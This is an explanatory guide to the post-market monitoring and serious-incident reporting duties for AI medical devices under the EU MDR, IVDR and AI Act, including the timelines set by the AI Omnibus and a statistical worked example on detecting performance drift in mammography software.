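# Monitoring AI medical devices and reporting serious incidents under EU law

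## Which rules apply to an AI medical device, and from when

A company that sells a medical device in the European Union must monitor how the device performs after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities. If the device uses artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) adds its own monitoring and reporting duties. For example, a hospital might use software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms (breast X-rays), with a radiologist deciding whether to call the patient back. If the hospital buys new X-ray machines, the software might start to miss tumours because the images look slightly different. Someone has to notice the problem, and it may have to be reported to an authority.

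The company that sells the software under its own name is the manufacturer, and it has most of the duties. Before it can sell software of this kind, it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The main law is the medical device regulation, or MDR (Regulation (EU) 2017/745). The IVDR (Regulation (EU) 2017/746) covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which examine samples taken from the body, and would apply to software that grades a digitised biopsy. An AI medical device (MDAI in EU guidance) can fall under either regulation.

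Both regulations separate post-market surveillance from vigilance. Surveillance lasts for as long as the device is in use. The manufacturer collects complaints, published studies and performance data, such as monthly counts of missed cancers at each hospital, and uses them to update its risk assessment. Vigilance means reporting to authorities, usually after a single event. The typical trigger is a device serious incident, meaning a malfunction or similar event that led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration of health or a serious public health threat. An example is a faulty update that hides a tumour and so delays the patient's treatment.

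The AI Act has its own names for nearly the same roles and tasks.

| | MDR and IVDR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company responsible for the product | Manufacturer | Provider |
| Hospital | Health institution | Deployer |
| Continuous collection of experience | Post-market surveillance | Post-market monitoring (Article 72) |
| Reports of single events | Vigilance | Serious incident reporting (Article 73) |
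| Supervising authority | Competent authority | Market surveillance authority |

The AI Act and the device regulations do not match exactly. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member-state representatives, published questions and answers on the two laws as MDCG 2025-6. MDCG (2025) warned against equating the AI Act's "deployer" with the device regulations' "user". The user is the person who handles the device, here the radiologist, while the deployer is the organisation under whose authority the work takes place. The two reporting duties also differ in scope, since for devices Article 73 of the AI Act covers only infringements of fundamental rights.

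### When a device counts as high-risk

Articles 72 and 73 bind only the providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 6(1) of the Act sets two conditions, and a device must meet both:

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, which include the MDR and the IVDR, or it is a safety component of such a product.
2. The product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, which for devices means an assessment by a notified body.

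The mammography software meets the first condition because it is itself a device. It meets the second because the MDR puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need a notified body.

The first condition is harder to apply when the AI is one part of a larger machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and tightened the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. A function that caps the radiation dose of an X-ray machine qualifies because of its purpose, while one that learns which screen layout a radiographer prefers meets neither test. To illustrate the failure test, the European Commission's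 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is efficiency, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. By the same logic, an image-sharpening function is a safety component if a fault could blur out a tumour.

On the second condition, MDCG 2025-6 sorts devices by their class under the device regulations:

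| Device | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|
| MDR class I, in general | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI products (no medical purpose, such as cosmetic lasers) | Yes, except non-invasive products in class I |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes |
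| In-house devices under Article 5(5) of either regulation | No |

A device's class determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, but high-risk status does not raise its MDR class. As MDCG noted, most AI medical devices are in class IIa or class B and above, so most are high-risk.

The exception that matters most to hospitals is for in-house devices. If a hospital's own engineers build a mammography program and the hospital uses it only on its own premises, under the conditions of Article 5(5), the program needs no notified body and is not high-risk under the AI Act, even if it does exactly what a commercial class IIa product does. The Act's prohibitions still apply to it. Because of the risks such devices carry, the MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board, its counterpart under the AI Act, have promised further guidance on them. Their joint answers are not binding, and only the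 Court of Justice can settle what the regulations mean.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under the laws in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under the laws in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply (Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112), and the substantive requirements have to be applied to manufacturers through the product law itself. The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing on the political agreement of May 2026, the European Parliament had proposed the same move for devices, but the final compromise left them in Section A. They are still there, although a pending reform of the device regulations would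 move them to Section B.

### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The original Act would have applied its high-risk rules to devices from 2 August 2027. The AI Omnibus postponed this to 2 August 2028, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the AI Act |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines due on fitting AI Act risk and quality management into existing procedures |
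| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts due under Article 2(13), on overlaps with product law |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and template due for the post-market monitoring plan |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI medical devices and other Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply, whatever their age |

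A few devices, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, fall under both Annex I and Annex III. MDCG held that Annex I alone should prevail in these cases. That would suggest the rules apply from August 2028, but MDCG was addressing conformity assessment and did not discuss dates, so manufacturers of triage software have reason to prepare for the Annex III date of December 2027.

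The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 cover no device until August 2028, although the AI Omnibus did not postpone them by name. Both articles are in Chapter IX, so under Article 113 they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a device high-risk, Article 6(1), is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Article 113 now delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of that chapter for devices until August 2028.

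No provision of the Act states this conclusion, and one policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, takes the opposite view. It lists both duties as in force for Section A products since 2 August 2026 and describes them as brought forward by the AI Omnibus. The change to Article 113 gives this view some support. The original article deferred "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations", a phrase wide enough to include Articles 72 and 73, and the AI Omnibus replaced that phrase with a list confined to Chapter III. The law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also limits the deferral to Chapter III, though the duty it names as not deferred is transparency.

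The evidence for 2028 is stronger. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives 2 August 2028 as the start of serious incident reporting for Article 6(1) systems. MDCG reasoned the same way in 2025 about another article of the Act, saying that a device is not a high-risk system before Article 6(1) applies, so the rules for high-risk systems cannot apply to it. The AI Omnibus also supports this date, because it requires the Commission to write equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 into machinery law by 2 August 2028 and, according to recital 42, that date was chosen to align with the start of the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) did give August 2026 for Article 73, but at that time the Annex III systems were due to become high-risk in the same month.

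Little turns on the dispute in daily practice, because surveillance and vigilance under the MDR and IVDR apply in full today.

### Products first sold before August 2028

Article 111(2) contains a grace period, which also weakens the case for 2026 as the start date. A high-risk system that is on the market before the high-risk rules take effect falls under the AI Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Any device on sale today is therefore outside the Act, including Articles 72 and 73, until at least August 2028.

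The scope of the grace period depends on what counts as the same system. EU product law normally applies to each unit separately, and MDCG read Article 111(2) that way in 2025. On that reading, a copy of the mammography software sold after the deadline would have fallen under the AI Act even if the manufacturer had been selling identical copies for years. But under Recital 39 of the AI Omnibus, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a "type and model" before the deadline may go on selling others without new obligations or certification as long as the design stays the same. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, also treats the first unit as decisive. However, the words "type and model" appear only in the recital, which guides how an article is interpreted but is not binding by itself. A manufacturer that relies on the grace period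 should keep proof of its first sale.

Suppose two companies make technically identical mammography programs. One sells its first copy in July 2028 and the other in September 2028, and in 2029 both sell a copy to the same private clinic. Since its first sale, the September company has had to have an AI Act assessment, keep a monitoring plan under Article 72 and submit reports under Article 73. The July company has none of these obligations. Both have the same duties under the MDR, so if either program misses a tumour and a patient is harmed, its manufacturer must report the incident to the competent authority. If the July company later extends its program to read three-dimensional breast scans, that is very probably a significant change of design, and the company must comply with the AI Act in full from then on.

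Smaller changes are harder to judge. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that a manufacturer plans and has assessed in advance under the Act do not count as substantial. A program from before August 2028 has never had an AI Act assessment that could cover planned changes, so it is unclear whether routine retraining on new images could end its exemption. The Commission has yet to issue the guidelines it is required to provide on substantial modification.

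Providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the grace period would otherwise continue. It is unclear whether public hospitals count as public authorities, which matters because they do much of Europe's breast screening. Hospitals have some ground to argue that they do not, because Article 111(2) refers only to public authorities, while Article 27, on fundamental rights impact assessments, uses the broader term "bodies governed by public law". That argument is weaker for hospitals that are departments of a regional or municipal government. Manufacturers usually sell the same product to public and private hospitals, so the cautious course is to treat August 2030 as the end of the grace period for the whole product.

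### Where device law may replace AI Act requirements

For devices that come under the AI Act, the AI Omnibus added a way to remove duplication. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt delegated acts (secondary legislation that supplements the Act) by 2 August 2027. These acts must specify where a Section A law such as the MDR already gives equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and limit the matching AI Act requirement to that extent. The overall level of protection must not fall. Parliament and Council then have three months to object, extendable by another three, so an act adopted on the last permitted day might not take effect until early 2028. Until such limits exist, as Taylor Wessing pointed out, manufacturers have to plan for both regimes in full.

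The power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which deal with matters such as risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. The Commission therefore cannot use it to exempt device manufacturers from monitoring under Article 72 or incident reporting under Article 73 of the AI Act. At most, it could reduce the paperwork behind those duties, because Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include procedures for both.

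## Building one monitoring system that satisfies both laws

Device law already requires the manufacturer of an AI medical device to have a surveillance system, so in practice the manufacturer adds the AI Act's elements to it. Articles 83 to 86 and Annex III of the MDR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), set out the requirements for that system. The IVDR has matching duties in Articles 78 to 81, under the heading *Section 1 Post-market surveillance*. The Commission amended the MDR twice in June 2026, but according to BSI's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1359 and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1451* (2026), those changes concern documentation checks and clinical investigations for implants and class III devices, not surveillance.

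### The surveillance plan and the periodic report

The surveillance system must "actively and systematically" gather data on the device for its whole lifetime, in proportion to its risk class. It rests on a written plan, which is part of the device's technical documentation. Under Annex III, the plan must cover at least these sources:

- serious incidents and field safety corrective actions (recalls, software fixes and similar measures on devices already sold)
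- non-serious incidents and undesirable side-effects
- the results of trend reporting
- specialist literature, databases and registers
- feedback and complaints from users, distributors and importers
- public information about similar devices

The plan must also set out in advance the indicators and their threshold values, a method for detecting a statistically significant increase in incidents, and the observation period over which the manufacturer counts them. For the mammography software, one indicator could be the share of confirmed cancers that it flagged. The plan must also include procedures for investigating complaints, taking corrective action and tracing affected devices, which for software means knowing which hospital runs which version.

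Finally, the plan must contain a post-market clinical follow-up plan, or a justification for not having one. Clinical follow-up is planned research on the device in use, such as a study that compares the software's results with a cancer registry. The IVDR equivalent is performance follow-up.

MDCG published general guidance on post-market surveillance, MDCG 2025-10, on 19 December 2025 (Al-Faruque, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*, 2026). According to OpenRegulatory's summary, *MDCG 2025-10* (2026), the guidance says manufacturers have to seek out information, for instance through surveys and registries, rather than just wait for complaints, and should start planning before the first sale. OpenRegulatory also advises linking every indicator to a hazard in the risk file, so that manufacturers know what they have to do when a value crosses its threshold.

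The manufacturer summarises its findings in a report, whose form and frequency depend on the device's class.

| Class | Report | Update | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR I | Surveillance report | When necessary | Competent authority, on request |
| MDR IIa | Periodic safety update report | When necessary, at least every two years | Notified body; authority on request* |
| MDR IIb | Periodic safety update report | At least yearly | Notified body; authority on request* |
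| MDR III | Periodic safety update report | At least yearly | Notified body and authorities, through EUDAMED |
| IVDR A and B | Surveillance report | When necessary | Notified body and authority, on request |
| IVDR C | Periodic safety update report | At least yearly | Notified body; authority on request |
| IVDR D | Periodic safety update report | At least yearly | Notified body and authorities, through EUDAMED |

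*Implantable devices follow the class III route.

A periodic safety update report gives conclusions on benefit and risk, the main findings of the clinical or performance follow-up, sales volume, and an estimate of who uses the device and how often. In its guidance on these reports, MDCG (2022) wrote that their main purpose is to show whether the benefit-risk profile has changed. There is no separate guidance on the simpler surveillance report, and Casus Consulting suggests using the MDCG guidance for reference.

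The performance of a class IIa program can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, so two years is a long time between reports. The report works as a summary, but the manufacturer has to check its indicators far more often than it writes a report.

### What Article 72 adds

Article 72 of the AI Act also requires providers to collect data actively and systematically over the system's lifetime, in proportion to the risks. Much of this repeats the MDR, but two elements go further.

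The first is the purpose of the data. Under the MDR, the manufacturer uses them mainly to judge safety, performance and benefit. Under Article 72, they must also allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Article 72 leaves the choice of measurements to the provider. For the mammography software they might include:

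| AI Act requirement | Possible evidence from use |
|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Whether patients at new hospitals resemble those in the test data |
| Logging (Article 12) | Gaps in the logs after an update |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Support calls in which staff misread the software's score |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | How often radiologists overrule the software, and whether that rate is falling towards zero |
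| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Sensitivity in each period, failures on unusual image formats, attempted intrusions |

An existing device plan probably covers most of the last row. It is less likely to cover human oversight, because a radiologist who has stopped questioning the software doesn't file complaints about it.

The second addition is an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant. For example, an X-ray machine might use its own AI to remove noise from images before the mammography software reads them. An update to the noise filter could then lower the detection rate without any change to the mammography software. MDCG 2025-6 calls this analysis the major change in monitoring and interprets it as also covering interactions with other devices and software. The article mentions only AI systems, but the wider reading is sensible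 in practice because an ordinary image-compression tool can also lower the detection rate.

### One plan or two

Under Article 72(4), manufacturers of Section A products can integrate the AI Act's elements into their existing plan, provided that the result gives an equivalent level of protection, or they can keep a separate AI Act plan.

For most device manufacturers, one integrated monitoring system is better than two separate ones. Monitoring under both laws uses the same complaints, logs and clinical data, and two teams that analyse them separately may reach conflicting conclusions about the same fault. Integration also reduces paperwork, though manufacturers keep all their duties under both laws. MDCG 2025-6 strongly encourages manufacturers to use the AI Act's general option of merging documentation, and notes that the Act already requires a single set of technical documentation for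 a device.

A separate plan suits a company that also sells high-risk AI outside medicine and wants one method for all its products. It is also easier to change if the pending device reform ends the direct application of Article 72 to devices, as it could. A manufacturer can get most of both advantages by writing one plan and putting the AI Act elements in a separate annex. Products in the grace period can then use the same plan without the annex.

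The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The AI Omnibus replaced it with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, eleven months before the high-risk rules start to apply to devices. Under Recital 41, the template is voluntary so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. However, Article 72(4), which the AI Omnibus did not amend, still refers to integration "using the template". Since recitals are not binding, a manufacturer that integrates its plans has some reason to follow the template, or at least to keep a table showing where its plan covers each element of the template.

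Until the template appears, a manufacturer can structure its monitoring plan around the list in Annex III of the MDR, follow MDCG 2025-10 for the methods, and add the two elements from Article 72(2). MDCG 2025-6 is still useful on how the laws interact, but its passage on the template describes the abandoned version.

### Where the data come from

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, partly to support post-market monitoring. For each mammogram, a useful log would hold the software version, the machine that took the image, the software's score and whether the radiologist agreed. Such logs can give an early warning even without data on diagnoses. If the software used to flag 6% of mammograms at a hospital and now flags 4%, something has changed, though the change may be in the patients rather than the software.

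Article 26 requires the hospital, as the deployer, to monitor the system according to the instructions for use, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The manufacturer can therefore use those instructions to specify what the hospital should check, such as the flagging rate after any change of X-ray equipment.

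The manufacturer needs confirmed diagnoses from the hospital because the logs show the software's output but not whether it was correct. Article 26 does not clearly oblige the hospital to send these diagnoses regularly, and Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. The manufacturer therefore needs to secure a regular supply in its contract with the hospital.

Some diagnoses also arrive much later than others. A woman whose cancer the software flagged may have a biopsy within weeks, but a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed may be found only when she notices a lump or attends her next screening, often two years later. Shortly after any monitoring period, the confirmed cancers are therefore mostly the ones the software caught, which makes its sensitivity look better than it is. To correct for this, the manufacturer can wait a fixed time, such as 12 months,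 before evaluating each period, and do the same for the baseline. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for that, so the contract should also set a longer retention period, within the limits of data protection law.

Comparing groups of patients may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. Article 4a, which the AI Omnibus added to the AI Act, allows providers and deployers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. A hospital relying on Article 4a would therefore do the counting itself and send the manufacturer only the totals for each group.

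### Why complaints miss performance drift

Performance drift is a change in a device's accuracy over time because the conditions of use no longer match those in which the manufacturer developed and tested it. This can happen even if the software has not changed. For example, new X-ray machines can change the images, a screening programme can invite younger women, or pathologists can change what they count as cancer. MDCG 2025-6 uses the term "dataset drift", and under its guidance, data collection should reveal subgroups in which a model underperforms, including over time.

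Complaints are a poor way to find drift, because each failure looks normal. Software with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even when it works as designed. If 20 hospitals each confirm ten cancers in a period and sensitivity falls to 85%, the average hospital goes from one missed cancer to one and a half, which nobody there would notice. Across all the hospitals, misses rise from 20 to 30, but only someone with the combined data can see that.

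Most evidence on how well reporting systems catch AI failures is American, because manufacturers' incident reports to European authorities are not public. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) studied adverse event reports to the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports. Babic and colleagues concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing the safety of AI devices, partly because reports of single events do not capture drift.

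*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This may be because recalls mainly catch faults present from the start, or because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. A recall also happens only if someone notices a problem, so the other 890 devices may be sound or may have gone unchecked.

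It is harder to establish how many problems go unreported. The US General Accounting Office estimated in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. American hospitals had no legal duty to report then, so the estimate is weak evidence of current rates. None of this research measures European surveillance directly, but it gives manufacturers good reason to count outcomes themselves.

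### A worked example with 200 cancers

Suppose the technical documentation lists the mammography software's sensitivity as 90%. In one observation period, hospitals confirm 200 cancers, of which the software flagged 170. The expected number is 180. Even if nothing is wrong, the count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2, so 170 is about 2.4 standard deviations below the expected number.

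The manufacturer then separates women under 50 from the rest.

| | Confirmed cancers | Flagged | Expected | Sensitivity | Standard deviations below expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 200 | 170 | 180 | 85% | 2.4 |
| Under 50 | 40 | 30 | 36 | 75% | 3.2 |
| 50 and over | 160 | 140 | 144 | 87.5% | 1.1 |

The younger women had a fifth of the cancers but six of the ten additional misses, while the result for the older women is well within normal variation. A manufacturer that looked only at the total would have seen a moderate decline that appeared to affect both groups, and an alarm set at three standard deviations would not have gone off.

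The bell curve is a rough approximation for a group this small, with only 40 cancers. It implies that a result 3.2 standard deviations below expectation would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 periods, but the exact binomial calculation gives about once in 200. That is still strong evidence if the manufacturer had decided in advance to examine women under 50.

A poor result in one subgroup is much weaker evidence if the manufacturer searched through many groups and picked the worst. With 20 independent groups of this size, the chance that at least one looks this bad by luck is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. With a looser alarm threshold that gives each test a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 tests rises to 64%. Real subgroups overlap, so these figures are approximate, but testing many of them still raises the chance of a false alarm.

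The plan should therefore name a few subgroups whose results might differ for a clinical or technical reason, such as those defined by age, breast density or X-ray machine model. For other subgroups, the manufacturer can either set a stricter threshold, for example by dividing the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, or check whether the shortfall recurs in the next period. It should also look for a cause. If most of the younger women were examined on a new machine, the shortfall may be due to the machine rather than their age.

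### When a decline becomes a reportable trend

A statistical alarm does not by itself require a report to the authorities. Under Article 88 of the MDR, the manufacturer must report a trend when three conditions hold:

1. There is a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects, compared with what the documentation foresees.
2. The increase could have a significant impact on the benefit-risk analysis.
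3. It has led, or may lead, to risks that are unacceptable when weighed against the benefits.

In the example, the method and threshold in the surveillance plan determine whether the first condition is met, so the manufacturer has to choose them beforehand. The other two conditions depend on how hospitals use the software. If two radiologists also read every mammogram, they will find many of the cancers the software misses. More of those cancers will go undetected if the hospital has replaced one of the radiologists with the software, and a sensitivity of 75% in younger women would then very probably meet all three conditions.

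The test is simpler for in vitro diagnostics. Article 83 of the IVDR also requires manufacturers to report any significant increase in "expected erroneous results" compared with the stated performance, apparently without a separate finding of unacceptable risk. A manufacturer of biopsy-grading software could therefore have to report a fall in sensitivity that a manufacturer of mammography software would first have to weigh against the device's benefits. The examples in MDCG's draft *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) reflect this difference, listing lower sensitivity and more false negatives only under the IVDR.

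Under the same draft, manufacturers should complete a preliminary analysis, including a possible cause and a risk assessment, before they send the first trend report. They should count events worldwide, and report if at least one occurred in the European Economic Area, Türkiye or Northern Ireland. They can choose the statistical technique. A companion draft, the European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, includes a question about whether the trend affects a specific group of patients, so the report would include a subgroup analysis like the one above.

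Trend reporting does not replace reporting individual events. A missed cancer that seriously harms a patient needs its own assessment under the vigilance rules, even if the overall rate of missed cancers is normal. It is a separate question whether worse performance in one patient group is also a fundamental-rights incident.

After the first report, the manufacturer has to correct the problem, and the competent authority can require further measures. Under MDCG's draft, a correction would count as effective when, for example, the number of events has fallen back below the threshold and no new countries are affected. To show this for the mammography software, the manufacturer would have to wait until enough new cancers had been confirmed in women under 50, which could take a year or more.

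## Deciding whether an event must be reported, and under which law

For every event, the manufacturer must decide whether it is a device serious incident, which requires a vigilance report under the MDR or IVDR, and whether it is a fundamental-rights incident, which requires a report under the AI Act. The two decisions are independent, so an event can require either report, both or neither.

### Is it a device serious incident?

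Article 2(64) of the MDR defines an incident, and Article 2(65) defines when an incident is serious. An incident is any of the following:

- a malfunction, or a deterioration in how the device performs
- a use error due to the device's ergonomic features, such as a confusing display
- inadequate information from the manufacturer
- an undesirable side-effect

An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health (even a temporary one) or a serious public health threat. MDCG explains these terms in a question-and-answer document, MDCG 2023-3. Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance to comply with MDR/IVDR* that the November 2024 revision dealt with erroneous results and indirect harm from in vitro diagnostics. Revision 2, the current version, made only editorial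 changes, according to Kemp in a diagnostics industry newsletter.

Mammography software never touches a patient, so any harm it causes is indirect. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026), a summary of the guidance, advises manufacturers to assess the clinical decision and its possible effect on the patient. Suppose the software gives a mammogram a low score, the radiologist relies on it, and the woman's treatment starts a year late. If her cancer becomes life-threatening during that year, the wrong score has indirectly led to a serious deterioration, even though the radiologist made the decision.

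It is less clear whether a missed cancer counts as an incident when the software is performing as documented, because a manufacturer could argue that the miss is not a malfunction. But the MDR exempts only expected side-effects from individual reporting, and only if the manufacturer has documented and quantified them and tracks them through trend reporting. Unlike the IVDR, it has no similar exemption for expected erroneous results, which suggests that a missed cancer with serious consequences needs its own report.

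The comparison is not conclusive, because the IVDR also defines an incident more broadly. Article 2(67) includes harm that follows from a medical decision based on the device's result. In the passage that Casus Consulting reproduced, MDCG interprets such harm as any harm to health that the test does not cause physically and directly. A manufacturer of biopsy-grading software therefore need not find a malfunction before treating a harmful wrong grade as an incident.

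Under Article 87(7) of the MDR, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an event involving its software is reportable must report it anyway, within the normal deadline. If similar incidents are common and well documented, the authorities can agree to accept periodic summaries instead of individual reports.

An event can be an incident even if a doctor made a mistake. If a radiologist misreads the software's score because high numbers mean danger on one screen and low numbers mean danger on another, the design contributed to the error. If she runs the software on ultrasound images against clear instructions, that is probably abnormal use, which is outside vigilance unless the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen it. Over-reliance is harder to classify, because a radiologist who stops checking the images when the software is usually right has made an error, but a foreseeable one that better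 design might have prevented. The manufacturer should therefore examine the interface and the instructions before closing a case as user error. An omission from the instructions can itself be an incident, for example if they don't say that the software was never tested on women with breast implants.

An event can be reportable even if no one was harmed. If a doctor or luck prevented the harm, the manufacturer has to consider what could reasonably have happened otherwise. OpenRegulatory lists the effectiveness of existing safeguards as a factor to weigh. If two radiologists independently read every mammogram and both see a tumour that the software missed, serious harm was unlikely. But if the software has replaced one of them, and the other looked again only because the patient mentioned a lump, serious harm was a real possibility and the event is probably reportable.

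### Is it a serious incident under the AI Act?

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it causes one of four outcomes, whether directly or indirectly:

- (a) a person's death or serious harm to health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights
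- (d) serious damage to property or to the environment

Because the outcome must actually occur, this definition does not cover near misses, unlike the MDR's.

Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits the reporting duty for AI medical devices to outcome (c), the infringement of rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). This avoids double reporting, because harm to health is already reported through vigilance. The AI Omnibus, as adopted, left Article 3(49) and Article 73 unchanged.

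| Event | Vigilance report | AI Act report |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update hides a tumour, and the patient becomes seriously ill | Yes | No |
| A malfunction exposes thousands of patients' scans to outsiders, with no effect on care | No | Probably |
| The software misses far more cancers in one ethnic group, and some patients become seriously ill | Yes | Probably, as a second report |
| A fault destroys an expensive scanner without endangering anyone | No | No |

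In the last case, a vigilance report would be necessary if the fault could have injured someone, for example by starting a fire. An event that falls under neither duty may still be reportable under other laws. A leak of scans can require notification under data protection law, and a hospital may have to report a major system failure under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity.

### What counts as a fundamental-rights incident

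Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* on 26 September 2025, and the consultation closed on 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the AI Omnibus was published in July 2026, the final guidance had still not appeared, and it does not seem to have been published since. The draft is therefore the best available indication of the Commission's view, but it is not binding.

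For devices, the draft restates Article 73(10) but leaves the space for an example blank, and its medical examples appear under causation. In one, an AI system's incorrect analysis of a medical image leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The Commission treats the AI system as an indirect cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the error. But software that analyses medical images for diagnosis is normally a device, so its manufacturer would report this harm through vigilance, not under Article 73.

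The causation test still applies to infringements of rights. Under the draft, it covers use for the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not incidents caused by unexpected user errors. The Commission also counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, so lower accuracy in one group of patients could qualify even if the software never crashed.

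The main difficulty is how serious the infringement has to be. Except for death, outcomes (a), (b) and (d) must be serious to count, but outcome (c) has no such threshold. On a literal reading, a manufacturer might have to report a single unlawful use of one patient's data. The European Commission reads the provision narrowly, arguing that Article 73 covers only serious incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. Under its draft, an infringement is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". The examples include recruitment software that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

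The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, which makes it hard for companies to design reporting procedures. That criticism concerned the whole definition, but it applies especially to outcome (c), which refers to an open-ended body of other law. The Commission's narrow reading partly addresses the problem by excluding minor infringements, but it does not specify how many people make a "large scale" or which obligations count. The Act itself also contains no scale requirement, and a court might reject one for a grave violation that affects only one person.

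### The deadlines, and whose awareness starts the clock

Both laws have limits of 2, 10 and 15 days, but the events that trigger them differ.

| | MDR Article 87 | AI Act Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure* |
| 10 days | Death, or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death |
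| 15 days | Other serious incidents | Other serious incidents |
| Whose awareness counts | The manufacturer's | The provider's or, "where applicable", the deployer's |

*For devices, Article 73(10) removes the infrastructure trigger. The 10-day limit matters only if a fundamental-rights incident also involves a death.

Article 82 of the IVDR has the same limits as the MDR. A serious public health threat involves an imminent risk of death or serious illness that may call for prompt action. An example might be stroke-detection software that fails in many hospitals at once. OpenRegulatory warns against applying the term to every fault that affects several devices.

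The reporting deadlines are outer limits, because both laws require the manufacturer to report immediately once it has established a causal link or finds one reasonably likely. According to Casus Consulting's summary of MDCG 2023-3, "immediately" means without intentional or negligent delay, and the reporting period starts the day after the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. A complaint to a sales representative can be enough to make the manufacturer aware, so staff need to pass complaints on quickly.

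If the investigation is unfinished by the deadline, both laws allow an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. For the mammography software, the first report might give the software version, what is known about the patient's condition and the suspected cause. The complete report can add an expert re-reading of the original image.

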